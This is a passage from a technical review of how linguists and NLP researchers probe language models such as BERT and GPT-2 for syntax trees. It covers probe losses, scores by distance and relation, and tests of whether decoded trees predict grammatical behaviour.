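In right-branching sentences, where the distance stays constant, accuracy also fell with depth but rose again towards the last clause. The study compares this U-shaped curve to human memory for lists, in which people recall the first and last items best. A simpler explanation may be that words near either end of a sentence have fewer neighbours that a probe could wrongly link them to.

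### Nouns between a subject and its verb

A single prepositional phrase often caused mistakes. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. A tree that contains mouse–moves and cat–moves cannot also contain the gold edge mouse–cat, because the three edges would form a loop. The study also reports more errors in the link between the preposition and its noun.

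Scoring only the subject–verb edge would count this tree as a success because it contains mouse–moves. Even scores broken down by edge type can therefore hide a mistake elsewhere in the same phrase.

The problem was milder in BERT-large. BERT's vector for "mouse" can contain information about "moves", while a next-word predictor's cannot, because the model computes that vector before it reaches the verb.

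Human speakers also sometimes make a verb agree with an intervening noun instead of its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", an example from *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023). Readers usually slow down at a verb that does not agree with its subject, but less so when another noun matches the verb.

People make this error only when the two nouns differ in number, whereas the polar probe did worse when the nouns had the same number. The two results may be compatible. In "The mouse by the cat moves", both nouns agree with the verb, while in "The mouse by the cats moves", only the true subject does. A speaker who wrongly treated "cat" as the subject of the first sentence would still say "moves", so an agreement test would not reveal the mistake. The polar probe also made more mistakes when the verb had the wrong form, as in "The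 mouse by the cats move", and people, too, make these errors more often in ungrammatical sentences.

People and the probe differ more clearly in how position affects their errors. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) found that two plural nouns after a singular subject caused no more human errors than one, and that closeness to the verb was not the main cause. Even with two plural nouns, people made errors 12.7% of the time. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023), people's error rate was similar whether the mismatched noun was near the verb or farther away. A noun right next to the verb was enough to make the probe produce mostly wrong trees, and its accuracy fell further with each added phrase.

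These experiments measure different things, since people choose or judge a verb form while the probe has to build a tree. Still, few readers would struggle to find the subject of "The mouse quickly and silently moves", so the probe's large drop on such sentences has no obvious human parallel.

### A score for each grammatical relation

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* calculated an attachment score by label, or UASL. For a relation λ, it is the share of gold edges with that label that the predicted trees contain:

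UASL(λ) = Σ_s |E_s(λ) ∩ Ê_s| / Σ_s |E_s(λ)|

This is the UUAS formula restricted to the gold edges labelled λ. The labels are used only to group the probe's results. UUAS is the average of the per-relation scores, weighted by the number of edges in each relation.

The study covers BERT-base, DeBERTa, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J. This table shows some of the relations that the probes recover best and worst in BERT-base. The last column gives the distance, in word positions, within which 90% of the links fall.

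| Relation | Example | Linked words | Score | Training edges | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | up to 40 cookies | up–to | Top | 1,393 | 1 |
| Passive auxiliary | the cookies were eaten | were–eaten | Top | 7,448 | 2 |
| "There" as a placeholder | there are cookies | there–are | Top | 855 | 4 |
| Relative clause | the cookies that I baked | cookies–baked | Lower middle | 7,686 | 9 |
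| Coordination | cookies and milk | cookies–milk | Lower middle | 24,378 | 13 |
| Loosely joined clause | I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer | learned–forget | Bottom | 1,643 | 17 |
| Adverbial clause | the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven | burned–forgot | Bottom | 6,210 | 17 |

The relations the probe recovered best mostly involve a small set of words in a fixed order, while those it recovered worst connect two clauses. Frequency does not explain the difference. The probe did worse on adverbial clauses than on passive auxiliaries, though the two are almost equally frequent, and worse on loosely joined clauses than on "there" as a placeholder, which is less frequent. It also recovered objects better than subjects, so in "The dog chased a cat" it would tend to find chased–cat more easily than dog–chased.

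Averaged over relations, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. The study modelled this for each relation and each depth in the network as

score at distance δ ≈ a + b ln δ

where a and b are fitted numbers and b is usually negative. Each doubling of the distance then lowers the score by the same amount. With b = −0.2, for example, moving from one word to two costs about 14 points, and so does moving from four to eight. The median share of variance that this formula explained ranged from 59% in DeBERTa to 78% in BERT.

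The formula works almost perfectly for negation and auxiliary verbs but fails for some other relations. Links between a verb and its clausal complement, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", cover the widest range of distances in the data, yet accuracy hardly falls as they get longer. This may be because verbs such as "think" and "say" signal that a clause will follow.

The construction can affect the predicted distance between two words even when their distance in the sentence stays the same. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* found that the predicted distance between subject and verb was shorter in "think he ate" than in "see him eat", although the two words are adjacent in both. The difference appeared in all 13 models tested, in most layers.

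### How varied a relation's heads are

The same study of grammatical relations found that probes do worse when many different kinds of word can serve as a relation's head. Entropy is the usual measure of variety, but it treats "cat" and "kitten" as being just as different as "cat" and "explain". The study therefore used a version that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

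Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have x as their head. Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. The inner sum is the average similarity of x to the relation's heads. If most heads resemble x, the sum is close to 1 and x adds little to the total.

Suppose a relation has only two heads, each used half the time. If their similarity is 0, the inner sum is 0.5 for each, and H is 1 bit, the same as ordinary entropy. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and H is about 0.15 bits. The study took the similarities from fastText vectors and got nearly the same results with BERT's own vectors.

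It then used a regression to predict each relation's score in BERT-base:

score ≈ 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 m + 0.163 s

where m is the mean of the logarithm of the distance and s is its standard deviation. One extra bit of variety among the heads lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. Doubling every distance lowers it by about 17 points, if the logarithms are natural. For a given mean, a wider spread of distances raises the score. This would happen if accuracy levels off at long distances, because long links would then cost less than short links gain.

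The three quantities explain 74% of the variance between relations in BERT-base, and 61% to 75% in the other four models. The study weighted each relation by its number of edges, so these figures mostly describe the common relations. They also measure how well the formula fits the 42 relations the study used to estimate it, not how well it predicts new ones.

The study interprets the effect of varied heads as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract representation of "subject" or "modifier" would work equally well for any word. Ambiguity could also explain the effect. Prepositional phrases have varied heads because they can modify nouns or verbs, and in a sentence like "She ate the pizza with a fork", choosing the right head would be hard even if the model represented the relation perfectly. The variety of a relation's dependents had no comparable effect.

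### Model, training loss or short edges

Some of these errors reflect the difficulty of the task. In *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019) tested full parsers that used BERT's vectors in 13 languages. The parsers found 91% of links between adjacent words, 80% of links between words three apart and 71% of links between words ten or more apart. They also scored 95% on articles but 71% on adverbial clauses.

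The parsers' drop of 11 points at three words is much smaller than the probes' drop of about 40 on the sentences with adverbs. The comparison is rough, because the parsers also had to get direction and labels right and worked on ordinary treebank text, but it suggests that some of the probes' difficulty comes from the probes themselves. Tree depth provides similar evidence. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, switching to an annotation scheme with taller trees lowered probe accuracy most in the languages where the trees grew most (a correlation of 0.82), while full parsers did about equally well with both schemes.

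Which links a probe recovers also depends on the language model. In the 2026 study, probes recovered long links better from deeper layers, and the 2025 study found fewer errors with intervening nouns in BERT-large. The general pattern is similar across models, but this does not show that the models cause it, because they all received the same kind of probe and training data. Results from the model trained on shuffled sentences do not identify the cause either, because its accuracy was already at chance and had little room to fall with distance.

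As adverbs separated the subject further from the verb, the polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe. Both learn a linear map from the same vectors, but the polar probe's loss also rewards correct directions and labels. Some of the structural probe's errors at long distances must therefore come from its training objective.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* suggests another cause, that most training edges connect adjacent words. This could interact with the structural probe's loss, which uses absolute error and so favours the median when the correct distance is uncertain. About half the adjacent word pairs in the Penn Treebank share an edge, but very few pairs ten words apart do. If the vectors encode two words' positions but give only weak evidence about their grammatical link, the loss favours predicting a short distance for adjacent words and a long one for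 distant words. The minimum spanning tree would then connect some adjacent words that share no edge and miss true edges between distant words.

Perceptron training applies a different correction. Suppose a probe predicts these distances for "The mouse by the cat moves":

| Pair | Gold distance | Predicted distance | Structural loss | Perceptron loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse–moves | 1 | 1.2 | Shortens it | No direct effect |
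| mouse–cat | 1 | 1.3 | Shortens it | Shortens it |
| cat–moves | 2 | 1.1 | Lengthens it | Lengthens it |

If the other edges are correct, the minimum spanning tree contains mouse–moves and cat–moves but not mouse–cat, so the perceptron loss adjusts only the last two distances in the table. Perceptron training does not fit typical distances, so it might do better on long edges, though most of its training edges would still be short.

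Training both probes on the same vectors and sentences, then scoring them by distance, depth and relation, would show how much the loss affects the results. If the perceptron probe recovered many of the long edges that the structural probe misses, the vectors would contain that information in linear form, and the structural probe's training would explain the misses. If both probes missed those edges, the next step would be to train on sentences with more of them. If the probes still failed, this would suggest that the language model doesn't encode the edges or that a linear map can't extract them. Training a non-linear parser on the same vectors could help determine which.

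Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not break down the perceptron probe's lead in English UUAS by distance or relation. The lead could come from recovering more long edges between clauses or more of the short, common edges that already dominate the average. A new comparison would need to include this breakdown and also test both probes on vectors without sentence context.

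## Direction, labels and the choice of grammar

"The dog chased a cat" and "The cat chased a dog" link the same nouns to the same verb. An undirected, unlabelled tree shows those links but not which animal chased the other. To show this, a probe must also recover the relations, such as subject and object.

### How much the undirected tree leaves out

A sentence of n words has n^(n−2) possible undirected trees. Any of its n words can be the root, and once the root is fixed, every edge must point away from it. Direction therefore multiplies the count by n. Each of the n − 1 edges can carry any of k labels, which gives

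n × n^(n−2) × k^(n−1)

directed, labelled trees. With five words and the 36 labels of Universal Dependencies, this is 5 × 125 × 36⁴ = 1,049,760,000, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out, compared with 125 undirected trees. If all trees were equally likely, picking one would take about 7 bits of information without direction and labels and 30 bits with them. Direction accounts for only 2.3 of the extra bits and labels for the other 20.7.

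Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that this larger space makes it harder for a probe to exploit the uneven frequencies of trees. The size of the space exaggerates the difficulty, though, because many labels can be predicted from the word alone. An article, for example, nearly always has the determiner label.

### Direction from predicted depth

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* adds direction by combining the distance probe with Hewitt and Manning's depth probe. The word with the smallest predicted depth becomes the root, and edges may run only from a shallower word to a deeper one. The Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm, which finds the best directed tree, then picks the permitted tree with the smallest total predicted distance. Edges that always lead to deeper words cannot form a loop, so the head of each word other than the root is the nearest shallower word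 by predicted distance.

The depths can correct mistakes in the distances. In Prediction 1, the earlier worked example, the minimum spanning tree wrongly links "chased" to "a" because "cat" is slightly too far from "chased". If the depth probe correctly places "a" below "cat", then "a" cannot be the head of "cat". Each word then attaches to its nearest shallower word, which is "chased" for "cat" and "cat" for "a", so the whole tree is correct. Wrong depths can also break edges that the distances had right.

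Directed trees are usually scored by UAS (unlabelled attachment score), the share of words with the correct head. On multilingual BERT, the combined probes reached a UAS of about 79 in the best languages. They used two square matrices with 1,179,648 entries in total, though smaller ranks worked about as well in preliminary tests.

### Labels from a second matrix

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, replaced the depth matrix with a matrix for labels. Every word except the root has exactly one head, so labelling the edges amounts to labelling the words. Their probe, DepProbe, multiplies each word's vector by the second matrix to get a score for each of 37 labels (the 36 relations plus "root"), and converts the scores to probabilities. It then builds the tree in three steps:

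1. Choose the word with the highest probability of being the root.
2. Run Prim's algorithm from that word, making each new word a dependent of the word it joins.
3. Give each new word its most probable label other than "root".

DepProbe takes its edges from the ordinary minimum spanning tree, so the label matrix cannot change UUAS. A wrong root reverses only the edges on the path between it and the true root. If DepProbe chose "cat" as the root of "The dog chased a cat", it would reverse the edge between "chased" and "cat" and leave the other three edges correct.

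Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared three methods on multilingual BERT in 13 languages, using 128 rows for the distance and depth matrices. The labelled attachment score (LAS) counts a word as correct only if both its head and its label are right.

| Method | Trained parameters | Mean UAS | Mean LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and depth matrices | 196,608 | 70 | None |
| DepProbe | 126,720 | 67 | 60 |
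| Full parser, including BERT itself | 183 million | 91 | 88 |

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute the three-point gap between the two probes to the more complex tree-building algorithm, but that algorithm only attaches each word to its nearest shallower neighbour. A more likely reason is that the depth matrix provides evidence about the direction of every edge, while DepProbe relies on a single choice of root.

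DepProbe labels each word from its own vector, without using its head's vector. It does nearly as well as the full parser on relations that involve a small set of words, such as articles and auxiliaries. It labels 85% of copulas correctly in English, where the copula is almost always a form of "be", but only 65% in Japanese, where more words can fill this role. It also labels many subjects correctly, although a noun like "dog" can be a subject or an object. The noun's vector must therefore contain information about its role in the sentence.

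The labels also help predict how well a full parser trained on one language will perform on another. Across 169 combinations, DepProbe's LAS had a correlation of 0.97 with the parser's. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the probe identifies the best training treebank 94% of the time, but that figure is how often it picks the better of two treebanks, which is easier than picking the best of 13.

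### Labels from the angle between vectors

The distance between two transformed vectors is the length of their difference, but that difference also has a direction. Chi and colleagues found that these differences cluster by grammatical relation, although the structural probe was trained without relation labels. Diego-Simón and colleagues designed the polar probe to make this pattern explicit.

The polar probe learns one matrix B with two losses. One is the structural probe's loss. The other compares pairs of gold edges by the cosine of the angle between their transformed differences, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. It penalises the squared gap between the cosine and its target:

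- 1 if the edges have the same relation
- 0 if they have different relations

The total loss is the structural loss plus ten times the angular loss. After training, the probe adds up the transformed differences for each relation to get a typical direction. A new edge receives the label whose direction is closest to parallel or antiparallel to its own, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head. This step requires no trained parameters beyond B. The probe worked best with 128 dimensions. Because it sets the direction of each edge separately, it can give a word two heads.

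The two losses cannot both reach zero, even on "The dog chased a cat". Suppose the subject, object and determiner relations have perpendicular unit directions s, o and t. With "chased" at the origin, "dog" is at s, "cat" at o, "The" at s + t and "a" at o + t. "The" and "a" differ by s − o, so their squared distance is 2, but they are four edges apart in the parse tree. The minimum spanning tree is still correct here, but it would be wrong for two adjectives on one noun because they would share a point.

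In practice, the conflict does not seem to make the polar probe recover fewer correct edges, since it matched the structural probe's UUAS. Diego-Simón and colleagues did not report DSpr, which would show whether the polar probe predicts longer distances less accurately. At layer 16, the polar probe's LAS was 70.2 on BERT-large, 62.9 on Llama-2-7B and 60.6 on Mistral-7B.

They also measured how often two edges with the same relation are more closely aligned than two edges with different relations:

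| Vectors compared | Score (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Model's own vectors, without a probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on a model with random weights | 50% |

The random model's score shows that the polar probe cannot create the alignment by itself. In the table, the structural probe's differences separate relations less well than the model's original vectors do, so the clusters that Chi and colleagues found may only be part of a pattern that was there before the probe was trained. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes partly from parts of speech. If nouns are in one region and articles in another, the differences between them will tend to point the same way.

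### Universal Dependencies and its surface-syntactic variant

All these scores treat one grammatical analysis as correct. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries heads. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root, attaches "room" to it and attaches "from" to "room". The longest path from the root in the UD tree has two edges. SUD makes "has" the root, and the longest path, has–chased–from–room–the, has four.

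*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* trained the combined distance and depth probes on the UD and SUD versions of treebanks in 13 languages. On multilingual BERT, UAS averaged three points higher for UD than for SUD at layer 7, and four points higher with a learned average of all layers. The difference exceeded ten points in Italian and Japanese, but in Basque, Finnish and Turkish it was small or favoured SUD. Cutting every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest, barely changed the gap.

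Tree height explains much of the variation between languages in UD's lead over SUD. The lead was larger in languages where SUD trees were taller than UD trees by a wider margin. Across languages, the average height was 4.2 edges in UD and 5.9 in SUD. In Japanese it rose from 4.4 to 8.2, while in Turkish, which expresses more grammar through word endings, it rose only from 3.0 to 3.4.

The preference for UD may come from the probes rather than from how BERT represents sentences. Full parsers built on BERT scored 89.9 UAS with UD and 89.6 with SUD, so the information needed for either analysis is available. Taller trees have longer distances for the structural probe to match and greater depths for the depth probe. A perceptron probe does not have to fit long distances, so training one on both schemes would test this explanation. If UD's lead disappeared, the structural loss would be the likely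 cause of the preference.

The comparison also does not settle Hewitt and Manning's claim that disputed choices in grammar affect distances less than they affect heads. Testing the claim would require DSpr for both schemes, but the study reports attachment scores instead.

### Sentences that differ only in generative grammar

Generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded, uses trees with silent elements and more nodes than words. A probe with one point per word cannot reproduce such trees. Kennedy (2025) tested for them indirectly in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* by comparing sentences that have the same dependency tree but different generative trees.

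One comparison is between "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". In many generative analyses, "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed", with an extra layer of structure and a silent subject. If the embeddings reflect this, words on either side of the clause boundary should be farther apart in the sentence with "wanted".

Kennedy trained structural probes on the Penn Treebank for eight models, from BERT-base to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and applied them to 33,120 sentences with six verbs of each type. This table gives the average predicted distances:

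| Pair | Dependency distance | "Wanted" type | "Seemed" type |
|---|---|---|---|
| they–annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they–to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they–him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy–him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The three distances that cross the boundary were significantly longer with verbs like "wanted". The distance between "annoy" and "him", which are in the same clause, did not differ.

UUAS could not reveal such an effect, because the correct tree is the same for both sentences. The method uses the distances themselves, so it requires a structural probe rather than a perceptron probe, whose distances have no fixed scale.

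A structural probe's distances are approximate. The predicted distance between "annoy" and "him" is 1.50 instead of 1, an error more than twice as large as any of the differences between verb types. If two verb types have identical dependency distances, those distances cannot explain a difference in the probe's predictions. But the cause need not be syntactic, since differences in word meaning or frequency can also affect the probe's errors.

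Meaning is a plausible explanation, since "wanted" describes its subject's attitude and "seemed" does not. Kennedy acknowledges that the results may reflect the extra role that "wanted" gives its subject rather than the size of the clause. The clause-size account also fits poorly with the results for "to". That word is inside the larger clause as well, but its distance from the subject differed significantly in only two of the eight models.

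### Questions with clauses of different sizes

Kennedy, in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, used three kinds of question: bare ("What did she see him eat?"), infinitival ("What did she expect him to ...") and finite ("What did she think he ate?").

"What" is the object of the last verb in each question, so the two words are one edge apart. In the generative analysis, the embedded clause gets larger from the bare question to the finite one. Kennedy applied Hewitt and Manning's probe for BERT-large to 18,252 questions and kept the 4,034 in which the probe linked "what" to the correct verb.

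Distances were clearly longer in finite questions, but the evidence for the full ordering is weak. The paper describes infinitival distances as longer than bare ones, yet the estimated main effect is negative. If the estimates are taken at face value, infinitival distances are longer only when "what" and the verb are more than about seven words apart. Kennedy considers that the probe may respond to whether a verb is finite rather than to the size of its clause.

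*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* extended this design to 13 next-word predictors with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It used 1,000 sets of three questions and measured the distances between other word pairs. Compared with the bare question, the distance between the embedded subject and its verb typically shrank by 0.10 to 0.29 in finite questions and grew by 0.08 to 0.31 in infinitival ones, depending on the model. The distance between "what" and the embedded subject grew by 0.10 to 0.50 in finite questions.

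The study explains this with phases, which are parts of a sentence that the grammar is supposed to complete as units. In a finite clause, one phase contains both the subject and the verb, which might reduce the distance between them. In an infinitival clause, a phase boundary separates them. But a similar boundary separates them in the finite clause too, so the explanation has to assume that the shared phase has the stronger effect. That assumption does not come from phase theory, which does not cover distances between vectors.

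Simpler causes could also combine, since "to" separates the subject and verb in the infinitival question and agreement might bring "he" and "ate" together. A control experiment used "expect" with both kinds of clause, as in "What did she expect he ate?". The infinitival distance was still longer than the finite one in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. In four models, however, the finite distance was no longer shorter than the bare one, so the control confirms the ordering but not the change of sign.

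### Activation patching and a simpler explanation

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another sentence and measures what changes. The study replaced the vector for a verb like "expect" with one for a verb like "think", or the reverse, but left the text unchanged, including "to" and the verb endings.

Inserting a finite-clause verb should move "what" and the embedded subject apart and bring the subject and its verb together. Inserting an infinitival verb should do the opposite. All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models, and were typically 0.2 to 0.6 in size. Swapping verbs of the same type had smaller effects. The study counted the largest significant change across three neighbouring layers, so the sign did not have to be the same in all three.

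This is good evidence that the main verb's vector affects how the model represents the following clause. It is weaker evidence for phases, because that vector may simply carry information about the kind of clause the verb takes.

An ordinary dependency account might even produce the same pattern. The study confirmed that its dependency distances were constant by using an automatic parser, which treats "him" as the subject of "eat". Kennedy's dependency trees for such questions treat "him" as the object of "see" or "expect", which puts it two edges from "eat". Suppose the probes' training treebank follows Kennedy's analysis, and the probes tend to link "what" to the first main verb by mistake. The distances would then be:

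| Pair | see him eat | expect him to eat | think he ate |
|---|---|---|---|
| what–him/he | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| him/he–eat/ate | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Finite questions would have a longer distance in the first row and a shorter one in the second, as the study found. Patching would also move the two distances in opposite directions, and the extra word "to" could explain the longer infinitival distance. The assumed mistake is plausible because Kennedy's probe linked "what" to the correct verb in only 22% of questions. Checking how the training treebank annotates these constructions, and which verb the 13 models' probes link to "what", would test this explanation.

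## Whether probe scores predict a model's grammatical behaviour

A high probe score shows that researchers can decode trees from a model's vectors. It does not show that models with more decodable trees are better at grammar, or that a model uses the decoded structure when it predicts words. Either of these claims could be true without the other. If all models used their trees but differed in how well they handled rare words, tree scores might not predict which model made the fewest mistakes. Larger models could also have both higher tree scores and better grammar without using the trees. Researchers need to compare models to test the first claim and change a model's vectors to test the second.

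### Tree scores and grammar scores in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues compared probe scores with grammatical behaviour in the same 32 models whose layers they probed. They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical respect, as in "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model succeeds if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BERT-style models and T5 do not directly give a sentence a left-to-right probability, so the researchers scored each sentence by hiding each word piece in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden pieces.

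The study used the structural probe, the orthogonal probe and a "head word" probe, which learns to pick out each word's head from all the other words. Like the perceptron probe, the head word probe learns from edges rather than from distances across the whole tree. The study did not include the perceptron probe or BERT.

Models with generally better vectors might score higher on both tree probes and grammar tests. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe with no syntactic target. It predicts the distance between two words with the same part of speech in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that don't vary with context.

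For each probe, the researchers fitted a straight line to 32 points, one per model. The horizontal axis showed the probe's average score on the acceptable BLiMP sentences, and the vertical axis showed the share of pairs the model got right.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

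For the structural probe, a 10-point increase in UUAS was associated with an increase of only 1.3 points in BLiMP accuracy, which could be due to chance. Scores from the control probe trained on the layers chosen for the head word probe were significantly related to BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.031), but explained only about 12% of the variance.

Agarwal and colleagues then repeated the analysis for each of 13 grammatical phenomena and corrected for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement, as in "The cats licked themselves" versus "The cats licked itself", had a significant link with tree scores. The corrected p-value was 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal one. The slope for subject–verb agreement was slightly negative and far from significant, even though subject–verb agreement seems to depend more directly on the tree.

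The anaphor result may be an accident. The control probe significantly predicted success on irregular forms, such as "broke" against "broken", so a probe can predict performance on one phenomenon without any syntactic training. This does not explain the anaphor result, however, because the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and including it in the analysis barely changed the structural probe's slope. The models also got roughly 93% to 100% of the anaphor pairs right, so the result depends on differences of a few percentage points.

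### Single edges and single sentences

Averaging probe scores over whole trees could hide a link between a model's grammatical behaviour and the probe's score on the one edge that matters for a pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore identified a critical edge in each acceptable sentence of four difficult sets. For agreement, this was the edge between the subject and its verb. For embedded questions such as "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked", it was the edge between "who" and "disliked".

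Researchers checked whether the structural probe found the critical edge in the same pairs that the model got right. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

This match rate is close to what unrelated outcomes would produce. If a probe finds the edge in 60% of pairs and the model independently gets 60% right, the outcomes match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pairs. But a low match rate can occur even when the outcomes are linked. If the probe finds the edge in 40% of pairs and the model gets 80% right, the outcomes match in only 60% of pairs even if the model succeeds whenever the probe finds the edge. Comparing the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe finds the edge with its accuracy on the other pairs would be more informative.

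A wrong tree can also contain the critical edge. The polar probe's parses of "The mouse by the cat moves" include it, but they also link "moves" to "cat", and that kind of confusion might produce an agreement error.

Another test compared UUAS between sentences from pairs that a model got right and sentences from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right.

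### How far the negative result reaches

The regression is stronger evidence against a strong link than against a weak one. The published slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope, so models that score ten points higher on UUAS could still score three points higher on BLiMP on average. A study of 32 models would detect a true correlation of 0.35 only about half the time. Several of the models are different sizes of the same system, including four versions each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5, so the sample contains fewer than 32 independent cases.

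The models' scores also fell within narrow ranges, which makes a correlation harder to see. Overall BLiMP accuracy was roughly 78% to 86%, and structural-probe UUAS was roughly 65% to 80%. Including much weaker models would widen these ranges, but might produce a correlation simply because most abilities improve together during training.

BLiMP is a reasonable test of grammar because it compares sentences within a pair, which removes much of the influence of meaning and word choice. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) analysed 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They found that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, while probability separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly. A model can still get some pairs right without a tree, for example by learning that "these" precedes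 plural nouns. Such pairs may dilute the overall result, but they do not explain why the tree scores also failed to predict subject–verb agreement.

The choice of layer is a more serious limitation. For each model, the structural-probe analysis used the layer with the highest UUAS on the Penn Treebank, but that score depends mostly on short edges, which are common. A different layer might encode the long subject–verb links better, or have more influence on the model's choice of verb. Testing the critical edges at every layer would show whether the choice of layer affected the result.

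Agarwal and colleagues go too far in arguing that their finding "preempts" the question of whether models use the structures that probes decode. A comparison across models can show whether differences in one score go with differences in another, but not what would happen inside one model if its tree changed.

### When the tree forms

*Derivational Probing* tested whether subject-verb agreement in BERT depends on the layer at which a probe can first recover the syntax tree. It used 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the correct sentence in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983.

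In BERT-base, the edges between the main verb and its dependents had a lower expected layer in the pairs the model got wrong, so they tended to become recoverable earlier than in the pairs it got right, while in BERT-large they tended to become recoverable later. In one pair that BERT-large got right, the edge between subject and verb became recoverable around layer 5, compared with around layer 12 in one it got wrong.

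*Derivational Probing* concludes that there is an optimal range of layers for building this part of the tree, and that building it too early or too late causes errors. The evidence is thin because it comes from only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the effects go in opposite directions. The error bars show variation across five training runs of the probe, not the uncertainty from having so few failures.

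The paper illustrates two failures, each with two plural nouns, as in "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". Agreement with the wrong noun would still have produced the right verb form, so these errors need another explanation.

### Editing BERT's vectors

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested use directly by editing BERT's vectors. Their method reverses probe training: it keeps the trained probe fixed and adjusts the embeddings until the probe's predictions fit a chosen tree. If a linear probe puts words i and j too far apart, a plain gradient step moves their vectors as follows:

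h_i ← h_i − 2ηA(h_i − h_j)

h_j ← h_j + 2ηA(h_i − h_j)

Here A = BᵀB, as before, and η is a small step size. The edited vectors then pass through the model's remaining layers. If those layers use the information the probe extracts, the model's predictions should change to fit the new tree.

Tucker and colleagues used ambiguous sentences with a missing word, so that two different trees were grammatical:

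| Sentence | Chosen tree | Words that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling | The boy and the dog are both falling | were, are |
| The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling | Only the dog is falling | was, is |
| When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran | "Vet" is the subject of "ran" | Adverbs such as "immediately" |
| When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran | "Vet" is the object of "scratched" | Nouns and pronouns such as "she" |

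They tested 243 sentences of the first kind and 60 of the second. Edits based on distance probes shifted BERT-large's predictions in the expected direction. The most effective was a non-linear probe with three layers. With it, imposing the plural tree significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at model layers including 6 to 14. Edits based on the depth probe had no consistent effect.

Researchers edited the vectors in a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, so that the vectors encoded a different syntax tree. If the model uses the tree, then given "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope, it should change its answer when the tree changes. The edits had only small and inconsistent effects on its answers, even though the probes scored well on its vectors and the edited vectors contained the intended trees. The experiment therefore gave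 no evidence that the model used the trees that the probes decoded.

The positive result for ordinary BERT is good evidence that its later layers use something related to the tree. Comparing two trees for the same sentence strengthens this evidence, because random damage to the vectors would not favour the right kind of word each time. But the strongest effects came from a non-linear probe, so they are weaker evidence that BERT uses the linear distances in Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis. The results also measure probability only among a few candidate words, so "were" can become more likely relative to "was" even if BERT gives both a low probability.

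A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the vectors may contain the same syntactic information in several places, and the probe may use one copy while the model uses another. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) addresses this with dropout probes, which are trained with a random part of each vector hidden. The probe cannot rely on a single copy, so it learns to use all the informative parts, and edits based on it should change whichever copy the model uses. In tests on models including a question-answering BERT, the paper found evidence that models use syntax where earlier methods had found none. The negative result from 2021 may therefore be due to the probes rather than the model.

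### Steering GPT-2 with a parser's decisions

Unlike BERT, GPT-2 computes each word's vector from only that word and the words before it. In "Even though the band left the party went on", "the party" at first looks like the object of "left". GPT-2 cannot revise the earlier vectors when it processes "went", but the probe's minimum spanning tree can still change. If the vector for "went" is closer to the vectors for "left" and "party" than those two are to each other, the tree loses the edge between "left" and "party".

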